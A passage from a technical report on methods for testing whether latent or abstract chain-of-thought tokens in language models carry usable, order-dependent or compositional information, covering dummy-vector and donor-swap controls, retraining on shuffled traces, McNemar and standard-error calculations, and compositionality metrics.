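Most of the dummies lowered scores little or not at all. The exception is Monet, which fell from 76% to 41% when the vectors were all zeros. Monet scored 78% with no vectors at all, so the zeros must have disrupted it. Testing only zeros would have made the vectors seem to carry a great deal of information.

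Viveiros and colleagues point out that if even one replacement doesn't lower accuracy, the model doesn't need its own latent tokens to reach that accuracy. A replacement that does lower accuracy doesn't prove the model needs them, because it may have removed something useful or may just have been unfamiliar input. The same is true of shuffling, so a drop under shuffling needs support from a test that uses a replacement similar to the model's usual input.

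### Another problem's trace

A donor swap is a control that replaces the reasoning trace with one the model generated for a different question. The symbols still follow each other in the usual way, and the only thing wrong is that the trace doesn't match the question.

In the best-known result of this kind, Zhang and colleagues exchanged traces and found that Llama 3 8B's accuracy with Coconut did not change. Their questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. They also tested three other models and counted how many answers changed.

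| Model | Verbal accuracy | Verbal answers changed | Coconut accuracy | Coconut answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1% | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% |

With verbal traces, Llama 2 and Falcon fell to about 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. That is the expected result if a model simply follows a trace written for another question. (Llama 2's starting score of 75.2% is identical to that of the much newer Qwen 2.5 and almost twice its own Coconut score, so it may be an error.)

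In the Coconut columns, the swap barely moved Llama 3's accuracy but changed almost 18% of its answers, with about as many becoming right as becoming wrong. The vectors had some effect, though not a helpful one. Judging these percentages also requires knowing how many answers change between two ordinary runs with no swap.

The experiment is also seriously limited as evidence about Coconut, because the models had learned to use their five vectors on PrOntoQA logic puzzles, while MMLU questions cover subjects such as law and medicine. That training did not teach them to store a fact about law in a vector. The result therefore shows that the vectors contribute little on an unrelated task, not that they never contribute. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that replacing the vectors with averages from other problems lowers accuracy on math problems. A donor swap should therefore use the kind of problem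 the model trained on.

For abstract tokens, the most informative comparison is between shuffled traces and donor traces, which come from other problems. A donor trace has the wrong content but looks normal to the model, while a shuffled trace has the right tokens in an abnormal order. If a donor trace of the same length lowered accuracy less than shuffling did, the drop from shuffling would be mostly due to unfamiliar input. If the donor trace lowered accuracy much more, and the wrong answers tended to match the donor's, the model would be following content. Ramji and colleagues report no donor swap.

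Swapping in a trace from another problem still makes the input somewhat unfamiliar, because the model wasn't trained on that question and trace together. Choosing traces from similar problems with different answers reduces the mismatch. Otherwise, a geometry trace attached to a probability question might disrupt the model for the same reason a scrambled trace does.

### Retraining on shuffled traces

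The last control gives the model a chance to get used to shuffled traces. If accuracy recovers, the original drop came from unfamiliarity. If it stays low after plenty of training, the order contained something that the shuffle destroyed. Nobody appears to have published this test for abstract tokens, but the remove-and-retrain idea carries over directly:

1. Have the finished model generate a trace for each training question, and store the traces.
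2. Make three copies of the model and train each on question, trace and reference answer. The first copy gets the traces in their original order, the second gets them shuffled, and the third gets empty traces.
3. Compute the training loss on the answers only, so that the second copy learns to read shuffled traces without learning to write them.
4. Generate traces for the test questions with the original model, and give each copy the same kind of trace it trained on.

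The second copy needs a new random order every time it sees a trace. A fixed shuffle, such as one that always moves the first symbol to the seventh place, would lose no information, and the copy could learn the new arrangement.

The difference between the first two copies estimates what order is worth to a model that can read both kinds of trace. Subtracting it from the original drop leaves the part due to unfamiliarity:

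unfamiliarity = (original model's drop under shuffling) − (score of copy 1 − score of copy 2).

For example, if the first copy scored 90.8% on MATH-500 and the second 88.8%, order would account for 2.0 points of the published 7.8-point drop, and unfamiliar input would account for the other 5.8. If the second copy scored 83.5%, order would account for 7.3 points.

The third copy is included because a model in the pointer-chasing experiment learned to solve the task without its trace. If the second copy recovers but does no better than the third, it has learned to ignore shuffled traces rather than read them.

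The pointer-chasing model also shows how large the effect of retraining can be. In a second version, the developer used an attention mask to block the answer's access to the question, so all information had to pass through the dots. This model scored 98% with five dots and 41% when given only one. A separate model trained with one dot from the start scored 98.4%, so one dot was enough for the task. The first model lost 57 points because it had learned to spread its work across several dots.

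The main limit of retraining is that it measures what a model could learn to get from the altered trace, while the question is often what the original model was getting from the intact one. A person can turn "mat the on sat cat the" back into a sentence, even though word order matters in English. A retrained copy might likewise learn to recover the original order of a trace from its symbols. A small loss after retraining therefore shows that the shuffle destroyed little usable information, but the original model may still have depended on the order.

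### Training with a single symbol

Another way to retrain the model is to give it only one abstract token. Every trace is then a run of the same symbol, so shuffling changes nothing and traces can differ only in length. With a limit of 128 tokens, there are at most 129 possible lengths, so a trace can carry at most about 7 bits.

Ramji and colleagues trained versions of the model with vocabularies of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 symbols to find the best size. On all three main benchmarks, scores rose with vocabulary size and then flattened or fell slightly. On HotpotQA, they rose steadily from 1 symbol to 64 and then declined. With reinforcement learning alone and no warm-up, the model stayed below its starting score at every size.

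The one-symbol version is a better control than the pause-token baseline because it goes through the same stages of training as the full method. The improvement from 1 to 64 symbols is evidence that the method does more than add positions. It is weaker evidence that order matters, since a model that used its symbols as an unordered set of cues would also benefit from a larger vocabulary.

Some of the rise might not come from content. Different symbols make positions easier to tell apart, which could help a model organize a computation even if the symbols carry no information about the problem. Brauer and colleagues found possible evidence of this when they had Kimi K2.5 write its own filler before solving systems of equations. It solved 28.7% correctly with no filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. Counting may also have given the model more positions, if the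 numbers took up more tokens than the dots.

The shuffling test would be more useful if it were run at every vocabulary size. With only one symbol, shuffling changes nothing, so any measured drop in performance must come from chance or a software bug. This case checks the whole procedure with almost no extra work. A drop that grew with the number of symbols would be consistent with the model using token order, but larger vocabularies also allow shuffled sequences that are less familiar to the model. The published results include shuffling only for the main models.

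### Models built to need their traces

A control that shows no effect is informative only if the procedure could have detected one. Checking this requires a positive control, a model whose reasoning trace is known to carry the answer.

Viveiros and colleagues changed the training data in two ways. In the first, they blacked out the part of the picture that contained the answer and gave the model vectors made from the missing part. Accuracy was 75% with those vectors and 59% to 61% with dummy vectors. In the second, the model saw a shape before and after a rotation and had to pick the same rotation of another shape from four options. The correct vectors came from an image that showed the rotation.

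| What the model received in the rotation task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct vectors | 86% |
| Its own vectors | 33% |
| Vectors from a random image of a rotation | 30% |
| Random noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Pause tokens, after training with them | 34% |

The model could clearly read useful vectors, but the ones it produced were no better than pause tokens. Shuffling or swapping these vectors would have had almost no effect, and a tester might have concluded that this kind of model ignores its trace. Giving the model a correct trace, where one exists, shows whether the problem is in reading the vectors or in producing them.

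A second model card from cds-jb, *qwen3-8b-parallel-cot*, describes a positive control for shuffling. The task starts with three digits in a ring and, at each step, replaces every digit with the last digit of the sum of its two neighbors. The model produces one continuous token per step, and each token holds all three digits. Each token has access only to the one before it, and the answer comes only from the last token. After six steps, the model reports the requested digit. It answered all 400 test problems correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. When the developer replaced the whole chain with one from another problem, the answer always matched the substituted chain.

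Shuffling the six tokens lowered accuracy to 46.5%. That looks as if the model can partly cope with disorder, but the arithmetic of the task explains it. The digits repeat every four steps, so the second and sixth tokens are always the same, and a shuffle puts the right digits in last place one time in three. When other digits land there, the one in question is still correct one time in five. The expected score for a model that simply reads the last token is

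1/3 + 2/3 × 1/5 = 46.7%,

almost exactly the reported figure. The model needs the right order to build the chain, since each step depends on the previous one. But shuffling the finished tokens seems to have tested only which of them came last. A task whose steps never repeat would make a cleaner control.

The masked pointer-chasing model is a good comparison for the ring model. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 8% when its five dots could no longer attend to the question, so it depends on them completely. But the dots are all the same token, so shuffling them can't change its score. Running the procedure on both models should show a large drop in accuracy for the ring model and none for the pointer-chasing model.

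## Deciding whether a drop in accuracy is large enough to mean anything

A drop in accuracy has to be larger than chance would produce before controls can explain it. A model that answers the same 500 problems twice will usually get two slightly different scores, and its score would also change on a different set of 500 problems. Ramji and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals for their shuffling results, so the calculations below are this report's own, based on the published MATH-500 percentages.

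### Treating the two runs as independent

The simplest approach compares each drop with its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a score p on n right-or-wrong questions:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the difference between two independent scores, the standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

| Abstract model | Correct, original traces | Correct, shuffled traces | Drop in points | Standard error | Drop ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
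|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 437 | 416 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | −0.2 to 8.6 |
| After RL | 453 | 414 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 to 12.0 |

By convention, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because one that large would occur by chance only 5% of the time. The loss of 39 problems after reinforcement learning is well above this threshold, and a difference of that size would occur by chance about once in 4,000 experiments. The loss of 21 problems before reinforcement learning is just below the threshold.

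These counts assume that each score comes from one pass over the 500 problems. Every MATH-500 score in the shuffling experiment is a multiple of 0.2 points, which is consistent with a single pass. In the truncation experiment, however, the abstract model scored 87.1% with 64 tokens. That would require 435.5 correct answers, so the score is probably an average over several runs.

### Comparing answers problem by problem

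The two runs are not independent, because the same model answers the same problems in both. A problem that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the other. The calculation that assumes independence counts all the variation in difficulty as noise.

McNemar's test avoids the problem by looking only at the answers that flip. Let b be the number of problems that the model gets right with the original trace and wrong with the shuffled one, and c the number that go the other way. If shuffling did nothing, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

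χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly stricter. When there are few flips, calculating the exact coin-toss probability is better, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does when comparing two models on Yiddish.

Ramji and colleagues don't report the flips. The published scores give only the difference, b − c = 21, for the model before reinforcement learning. That model got 63 problems wrong with its original traces, and the table shows how the result depends on how many of those 63 it got right after the shuffle.

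| Wrong answers that became right (c) | Right answers that became wrong (b) | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 19.0 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 31 | 9.8 | 0.002 |
| 21 | 42 | 6.3 | 0.01 |
| 42 | 63 | 3.8 | 0.051 |
| 52 | 73 | 3.2 | 0.07 |
| 63 | 84 | 2.7 | 0.10 |

The loss of 21 is significant unless at least 42 of the 63 wrong answers became right, or at least 47 without the cautious correction. At 47, the model would solve 75% of the problems it had just failed and 84% of those it had just solved, so failing a problem would be very weak evidence that it was hard. Treating the runs as independent makes the even stronger assumption that the model does equally well on both groups, in which case about 52 of the 63 would have become right.

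The true number is probably much lower. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models and finds that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. Here, that would correspond to about 21 of the 63 wrong answers becoming right, and the drop would be 2.7 standard errors before reinforcement learning and 5.2 afterward. The smaller drop is therefore probably real too, although this is only a rough guide because the finding comes from comparing different models, not one model with two versions of its trace.

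The drop after reinforcement learning is statistically significant no matter how many answers the shuffle changed from wrong to right. The model originally got only 47 problems wrong, and even if it got all of them right after the shuffle, the p-value would be about 0.001.

A result from Brauer and colleagues shows how much pairing can help. When they gave DeepSeek V3 a counting sequence as filler, 135 of 1,500 answers to addition questions flipped from wrong to right, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 0.0005. That p-value implies that about 83 answers flipped the other way, for a net gain of around 3.5 points. An unpaired test, which treats the two runs as independent, would give a p-value of about 0.02 for the same gain.

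HotpotQA needs a different paired test because F1 gives partial credit. For such scores, *MameLoshnLM* uses a paired t-test on the difference between the two scores for each item. Without the individual scores, the formula for right-or-wrong questions can still provide an upper limit on the standard error, since Miller notes that it tends to overstate the error when scores can be fractions. On the 500 HotpotQA questions, the drop is at least 1.7 standard errors before reinforcement learning and 2.8 after, even if the runs are treated as independent.

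### Did reinforcement learning make order matter more?

Ramji and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning makes the model more sensitive to order. Testing this means comparing two drops, of 7.8 and 4.2 points. The difference between them could still be due to chance, even though one drop is clearly significant and the other is borderline.

The extra drop is 3.6 points. Four scores contribute to it, each with its own error, so its standard error is √(2.1² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points. The extra drop is only 1.2 times its standard error. Wang's rule of thumb would raise that ratio to about 1.6, still below 1.96.

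The drop from shuffling also grew on the other two benchmarks, by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.4 on HotpotQA, which gives the claim some support. If reinforcement learning had no effect on sensitivity to order, all three drops would grow by chance one time in eight. The verbal model's drops also grew on all three benchmarks. But these results all come from the same few trained models, so they can't show whether another training run would give the same result.

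With a single run per condition, MATH-500 is too small to reliably detect a true increase of 3.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 2,900 problems if the runs were independent, or about half that if the results were paired by problem. MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, has 5,000 problems.

Repeating the measurement on the same problems would also help. Wang separates the noise caused by a model's varying answers to the same question from the noise caused by the choice of questions. In paired comparisons on MATH-500, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much error as the varying answers. Averaging over many answers per problem could therefore cut the standard error by more than half.

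### How much scores change between runs

Ramji and colleagues report the intact-trace score in several places, which gives a rough idea of how much it varies. For MATH-500 after reinforcement learning, their truncation results contain two different figures.

| Condition | Main results | Truncation experiment | Shuffling experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, after RL | 90.8 | 90.8 and 90.6 | 90.6 |
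| AlpacaEval, after RL | 60.8 | 60.6 | 60.3 |
| HotpotQA, after RL | 58.8 | 58.6 | 57.9 |
| MATH-500, before RL | 88.0 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| AlpacaEval, before RL | 55.9 | not reported | 55.6 |
| HotpotQA, before RL | 53.7 | not reported | 53.3 |

The largest gap is 0.9 points, on HotpotQA, where shuffling lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Variation of this size can't explain the main drops, but it matters more for the claim about reinforcement learning. With the main results as the baseline, the MATH-500 drops would be 4.8 and 8.0 points, and the extra drop would shrink from 3.6 points to 3.2.

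The shuffling experiment also has the lowest score, or ties for the lowest, in all six rows. If the differences were random, its score would be lower than the main result in all six rows only one time in 64. The experiments may differ in some small, systematic way, perhaps in how the software reassembled the prompt.

The few repeated entries give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs, and some may be copies instead of new runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran many models on MATH-500 three times each. For the 19 models that scored above 80%, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points and was typically around 0.8. If the four scores used to calculate the extra drop varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the extra drop would have a standard deviation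 of about 1.6 points. The extra drop of 3.6 points is a little over twice that.

This looks like stronger evidence than the 1.2 standard errors above, but repeated runs only show how the score varies on these 500 problems, not how it would change with 500 others. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly in one but not the other. So the extra drop could be real for these problems and still be weak evidence about mathematics problems in general. The shuffled scores may also vary more than ordinary ones, because each new run would use new permutations.

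### The share of the trace's benefit that shuffling removes

A drop of 7.8 points can be statistically clear and still be hard to interpret without knowing how much the trace added. As with truncation, the remedy is to divide by the trace's whole benefit, which here gives the share lost:

S = (A_original − A_shuffled) / (A_original − A_empty),

where A is the accuracy in each condition. If S is 0, shuffling cost nothing. If S is 1, the shuffled trace was worth no more than an empty one.

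Chen and colleagues' programming results, described earlier, include all three scores. Shuffling lines lowered OLMo's score by 9.6 points and GPT-OSS's by 6.9, but OLMo's traces had added 48 points and GPT-OSS's only 28. Shuffling therefore removed 0.20 of OLMo's gain and 0.24 of GPT-OSS's, so OLMo doesn't seem to depend more on line order despite its larger drop.

Abstract Chain-of-Thought does not give a score for an empty trace. The score of another version of Qwen3-8B can be used instead, but whether a drop in accuracy then seems large enough to mean anything depends almost entirely on which version is used.

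| Stand-in for the empty trace | Its MATH-500 score | S before RL | S after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| No further training | 82.4 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Training on answers only | 85.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Stepwise internalization | 88.6 | no benefit to lose | 3.9 |

Shuffling after reinforcement learning may have removed two thirds of the trace's benefit, nearly all of it, or more than all of it, depending on the stand-in used. It is unclear even whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers S, because S rises if we use either of the two lower stand-ins but falls if we use the model trained on answers only. None of the four stand-ins is a proper substitute, because the abstract model was trained separately.

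A value of S above 1 means that the model did worse with the shuffled trace than with no trace. Lost information can't explain that, so the shuffled trace must be actively harming accuracy. If S were really 1.6, about three of the 7.8 points would come from this harm, and the whole drop would overstate how much the original order helped.

S becomes unreliable when the trace improves accuracy only slightly, because small errors in the denominator change S a lot. If the empty-trace score were 85.8%, the trace's benefit would be 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.0 for independent runs, so S could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to about 10 from that error alone. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but useful for more complicated estimates, and S is one of those. To bootstrap S, the researcher would draw 500 problems at random from the original 500, allowing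 repeats, recompute S from all three scores, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much S varies. If the benefit might be zero, it is better to report the two differences separately.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat all of these calculations without running the model. For a shuffling test, that requires the following:

- Publish the result for every problem in every condition, so that readers can count the flips in both directions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* does this for all 19 of its models, and readers can recompute its figures without a GPU.
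- Use at least ten permutations per trace and average the scores for each problem before calculating a standard error. Twenty shuffles of 500 problems are not 10,000 independent observations. McNemar's test needs a single right-or-wrong result per condition, so use a paired t-test on the averages.
- Run the unshuffled condition several times as well. This shows how many answers flip when nothing has changed.
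- Give a 95% interval for the drop itself, not just for the two scores. A claim that training changed the drop needs its own interval, and preferably more than one training run.
- State whether each interval covers only these problems or the wider set of problems like them.
- Keep the model's usual sampling settings. Miller advises against making its choices less random just to reduce noise, because this can change the scores and even increase the variation between questions.
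- Report the empty-trace, filler, random-symbol and donor-swap scores for every version of the model, both before and after reinforcement learning.

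## Tests that look for compositional structure directly

Because shuffling can't distinguish a holistic code from a compositional one, a researcher has to look at what individual symbols do. Three findings would be direct evidence that a code is compositional:

- A symbol makes the same contribution in different traces.
- Replacing the symbol changes the answer in a way the researcher can predict.
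- Known symbols work in combinations the model has never seen.

*Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) uses the term naïve compositionality for codes whose symbols stand for parts of the input independently of each other. This is easier to test than the formal definition but stricter, since even in natural languages a word's meaning often depends on its neighbors. Ramji and colleagues report none of these tests for abstract tokens, so the protocols below are proposals.

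### A task whose steps are known

Predicting the effect of a symbol requires knowing which steps a problem involves. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* includes a task that would suit this, finite-state function composition. A state is a number from 0 to N − 1, and an operation is a fixed table that sends each state to a state. The question gives a starting state and a list of operations to apply in order. If operation f₁ sends 4 to 7 and f₂ sends 7 to 2, then starting at 4 and applying f₁ and f₂ gives 2. The tables are random, so a model can't have learned them before training on the task.

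A researcher could train a model on this task with the warm-up and reinforcement learning of Abstract Chain-of-Thought, using state-by-state solutions as the verbal reasoning. This would show whether the training method can produce a compositional code at all, in a setting where the researcher could recognize one. The results would not transfer directly to a model trained on general problems. The problems need to be long enough that the trained model fails with an empty trace, because otherwise it doesn't need the symbols.

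### Does a symbol contribute the same thing everywhere?

This test produces a dictionary of symbols, which the later tests rely on.

1. Generate traces for several thousand problems and divide the problems into two halves.
2. In the first half, count how often each symbol occurs with each operation and each intermediate state. Do the same for runs of two or three symbols, since the unit of meaning may be longer than one symbol.
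3. Write down the best match for each symbol or run.
4. Check these matches in the second half, separately for different neighboring symbols and different positions.

Suppose the symbol G appears in 95% of traces for problems that include f₃ and in 5% of the others. If this holds regardless of the symbols around it, G is a good candidate for the symbol that represents f₃. If G appears with f₃ after the symbol A but with f₅ after B, it has no stable meaning of its own, although the pairs AG and BG might.

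Checking each match on the second half of the data helps rule out coincidences. Each of the 64 symbols could match any of eight operations or ten states, which gives 1,152 possible matches, and some will look convincing by chance. Even a match that holds up is only a correlation, so the model may write the symbol without ever using it.

### Replacing one symbol

The best template for a substitution test comes from research on written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out long multiplications and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They then replaced one intermediate number in its written reasoning with a random one and let the model continue. They counted an intervention as successful only if the output matched what the altered number implied.

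In one example, Zhu and colleagues changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is what the wrong carry should produce. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because if unfamiliar input had merely disrupted the model, there would be no particular reason to expect 59,471.

The interventions succeeded less often on multiplication than on the grid problems, mostly because the model took shortcuts. In one case, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit, but the model still gave the original result for that part of the multiplication. The step amounted to multiplying 7,967 by 1, and the model seems to have copied the number without using the digits it had just written. A substitution can therefore fail even when the symbol has a clear meaning, because the model doesn't use it in that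 step, so a test set full of easy steps would make a code look less compositional than it is.

Zhu and colleagues knew what their numerals meant. With abstract tokens, the dictionary has to supply the predictions:

1. Take a trace from the second half of the data and replace one symbol with another of the same kind, such as one operation with another.
2. Before running the model, work out which answer the altered trace should give.
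3. Close the trace, force an answer and compare it with the prediction.
4. Repeat the comparison with the dictionary's entries scrambled, to see how often predictions come true by chance.

With ten possible states, scrambled predictions should be right about 10% of the time. A 60% success rate for the real predictions would be hard to explain without a compositional code. Replacing a symbol in a holistic code would also change answers, but the dictionary would not predict the new answers.

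A symbol can have the same meaning everywhere but change the answer by different amounts in different contexts. Replacing "+3" with "+5" raises the result by 2 if nothing follows and by 4 if "×2" follows. A researcher therefore has to use the rule for combining symbols to predict the effect of a replacement. Checking only for a constant effect would lead them to reject a compositional code.

The question can also interfere because it still names the original operation, and the model may follow it instead of the trace. Recording the probability of the predicted answer, as well as the answer the model gives, would pick up partial effects. Later symbols may cause a similar conflict if they store results computed before the substitution, so it is worth running the test both with those symbols unchanged and with the model regenerating them.

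Chang and colleagues already have a decoder that translates the symbols into text, which makes a direct test easier. In one of their examples, the decoded reasoning calculates 180 and then 540 correctly but gives the distance in miles instead of meters. They take such cases as evidence that the symbols are interpretable. However, the decoder reads the whole trace, so it could have learned translations for whole strings rather than for individual symbols. Replacing one symbol and checking whether only one step of the decoded text changes would test this.

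### New combinations of known symbols

Eight operations form 64 ordered pairs. A researcher could withhold six of these pairs from training, chosen so that no two share a first operation or a second operation. Each operation would still come first in at least seven of the remaining pairs and second in at least seven. The withheld pairs must also be absent from longer training problems and from every stage of training.

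After training, the researcher tests the model on problems that contain the withheld pairs and compares its accuracy with and without the trace. If the model does about as well on these pairs as on familiar ones, but only with the trace, then the trace supports new combinations. The researcher can then use the dictionary to check whether the trace contains the expected symbols.

This test requires the model both to write a new combination and to read it. To test reading alone, the researcher can build the trace by hand. If the model has produced traces for "f₁ then f₂" and "f₃ then f₄", the researcher can join the part that stands for f₁ to the part that stands for f₄ and attach the result to a question about the withheld pair, "f₁ then f₄". A model that fails with its own trace but succeeds with this one can read the new combination but can't write it correctly.

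Success on unseen combinations would not prove that the code is compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues withheld 10% of attribute combinations from the networks in their communication game. Some networks handled more than 98% of the unseen combinations even though their codes scored close to zero on measures of compositionality. Accuracy on new combinations correlated significantly with at least one of the three measures in only four of 141 settings.

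Failure is not conclusive either. The networks in that experiment generalized badly when the objects had few attributes and values, and almost perfectly when they had many more. If a model failed with eight operations, it would make sense to repeat the test with 30, which form 900 pairs, before concluding that its code is holistic.

### Patching hidden states

Several experiments have come close to these tests by patching, which means replacing the hidden states at chosen positions with states from another run. One patched a version of CODI built on Llama 3.2 1B, and was run by the same researchers whose three-mode design Dilgren and Wiegreffe borrowed. It used problems that take three steps to solve. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits another 2. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24.

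The researchers first used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to a hidden state to see which token it most resembles. This showed the first intermediate result at the third of six latent vectors and the second at the fifth. They then replaced these two vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if the other problems had the same intermediate value and fell noticeably if they had a different one. The same replacements at the other positions had no effect.

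A further test replaced the fifth vector with an average vector that stood for a different number. The model gave the answer implied by that number much more often than with a random vector, although the rate was not very high. One reason may be that the question still pointed to the original answer.

This is good evidence that a vector makes the same contribution in different problems, and some evidence that replacing it has a predictable effect. It is weaker evidence about new combinations, because all the problems came from 20 templates with the same number of steps.

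Brauer and colleagues ran a similar test on filler tokens. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", followed by 50 dots. For 405 pairs of questions that differed in only one of the two numbers, they copied the stored states at the dots from one question to the other and measured how far this raised the first question's answer in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

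| Positions copied | Rise of the other question's answer |
|---|---|
| The whole filler region | 70 places, from 88th to 18th |
| The 12 positions where the logit lens often finds the first number | 65 places |
| The remaining 41 positions | 12 places |

The 12 positions recover 93% of the full effect for the first number, and 16 positions recover 85% for the second. Each number has its own positions among the dots, and the researchers could change one number without changing the other.

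The effect is real but partial, since the model doesn't output an answer ranked 18th. On an easier task with one number to recall and 100 dots, copying all of the filler states made the model output the other question's answer 13% of the time. On systems of equations, copying the states changed 35% of answers, but only 6% of all answers became the other question's, so most of the changes were damage rather than a clean swap of one value for another.

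Every visible symbol in this experiment was a dot, so the string of symbols had no structure, yet the hidden states had separate parts for separate numbers. Compositional structure in the hidden states therefore does not show that the symbols are compositional. Ramji and colleagues make their claim about the abstract vocabulary, so testing it requires changing the symbols and letting the model recompute its hidden states. The difference also matters for oversight, because an overseer could use the structure that Brauer and colleagues found only with access to the hidden states.

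### Where step-by-step structure breaks down

Latent traces can have a clear structure on short problems and lose it on longer ones. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* studies small CODI models trained on a task where each step multiplies a running value by a new input, adds 1 and takes the result modulo 50. With two or three steps, the intermediate values appeared in the latent vectors. With four or more, usually only the last one or two did. On problems with 31 steps, varying the number of latent vectors between 1 and 20 didn't make the model work through more of the steps.

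When the divisor was 41 instead of 50, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value disappeared from the latent vectors. The paper attributes this to steps that discard information when the divisor is 50. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders, so most of what happened earlier no longer matters and a model can often answer from the last few inputs. Since 41 is prime, no step in the task discards information, and the model has to keep track of the entire sequence.

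The finite-state task showed the same pattern when the researchers varied how many of the tables could be reversed. A test of abstract tokens should therefore use reversible tables, which leave less room for shortcuts, and report results separately for each problem length. It would be fairer to start with problems of two or three steps, because CODI lost its step-by-step structure on long problems of this kind.

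Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, examined how latent steps affect each other. They set one of the six latent vectors to zero in Coconut and CODI and let the model continue. On grade-school word problems, this changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, for several models, and the middle steps often mattered most. On commonsense questions, it usually changed fewer than 10% of answers.

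They also read out the model's prediction at each later step to see where the change had its largest effect. In verbal reasoning, each step mainly affected the next one, but in latent reasoning the effect often skipped steps. In Coconut, it often went straight from an early vector to the last one.

This fits poorly with a trace in which every vector applies one operation to the previous result, but it doesn't rule out a compositional code. In (3 + 5) × (2 + 4), for example, the result of the first sum isn't used in the second sum, only in the multiplication that follows. Zeros can also disrupt a model just because they are unfamiliar, as they did with Monet, so it would be useful to repeat Li and colleagues' experiment with average vectors instead of zeros.

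### Scoring a whole code

Researchers who study emergent communication, the codes that neural networks develop to talk to each other, have several ways to score a code as a whole. The standard one is topographic similarity, which measures whether similar meanings have similar messages:

topsim = ρ(d_meaning(i, j), d_message(i, j)), taken over all pairs of meanings i and j.

Here d_meaning is the distance between two meanings, such as the number of attributes in which they differ. The distance between two messages, d_message, is usually the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The symbol ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank orders of the two sets of distances.

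This measure distinguishes the positional code from the holistic code, which shuffling could not do. In the positional code, two messages always differ in as many symbols as their meanings differ in digits, so the topographic similarity is 1. In the holistic code, the meanings 00 and 01 differ in one digit, but their messages, "aa" and "bb", differ in both symbols. The meanings 00 and 11 differ in both digits, but their messages, "aa" and "ba", differ in only one symbol. Over all six pairs of meanings, the correlation is −0.5.

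Topographic similarity doesn't show how a code combines its parts. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore added two more specific measures. Positional disentanglement asks whether each position in a message is informative about only one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) Σ_j [I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j).

L is the length of the message, s_j is the symbol in position j, and I is mutual information. The attribute a₁ has the highest mutual information with s_j, and a₂ has the second highest. Dividing by the entropy H(s_j), which measures how much the symbol varies, puts every position on the same scale. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula with the count of each symbol in place of the symbol at each position, so order doesn't affect it.

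| Measure | Positional code | Holistic code | Order-free code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The holistic code scores 0.5 on positional disentanglement because its first symbol happens to reveal the second digit. The positional code scores 0 on the bag-of-symbols measure, below the holistic code, because the counts of 0s and 1s in a message give equal information about both digits. The order-free code scores 1 on positional disentanglement only because its sender always uses the same order, and it would score 0 if the sender chose the order at random. A low score can therefore mean that the code combines its parts in a way the measure wasn't designed to detect.

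The measures also differ in how well a high score predicts generalization. In the experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues, 90% of codes with a positional score above 0.5 reached more than 80% accuracy on unseen combinations, compared with 50% for the bag-of-symbols measure and 11% for topographic similarity. More compositional codes were also easier for new networks to learn. The correlation between positional score and learning speed was 0.87 for new receivers with the original architecture and 0.35 for receivers with a different one.

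Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, takes a different approach called tree reconstruction error. The researcher specifies the parts of each meaning and a rule for combining them, then searches for the representation of each part that best rebuilds the actual messages. For an input x with parts p₁ and p₂, the error is

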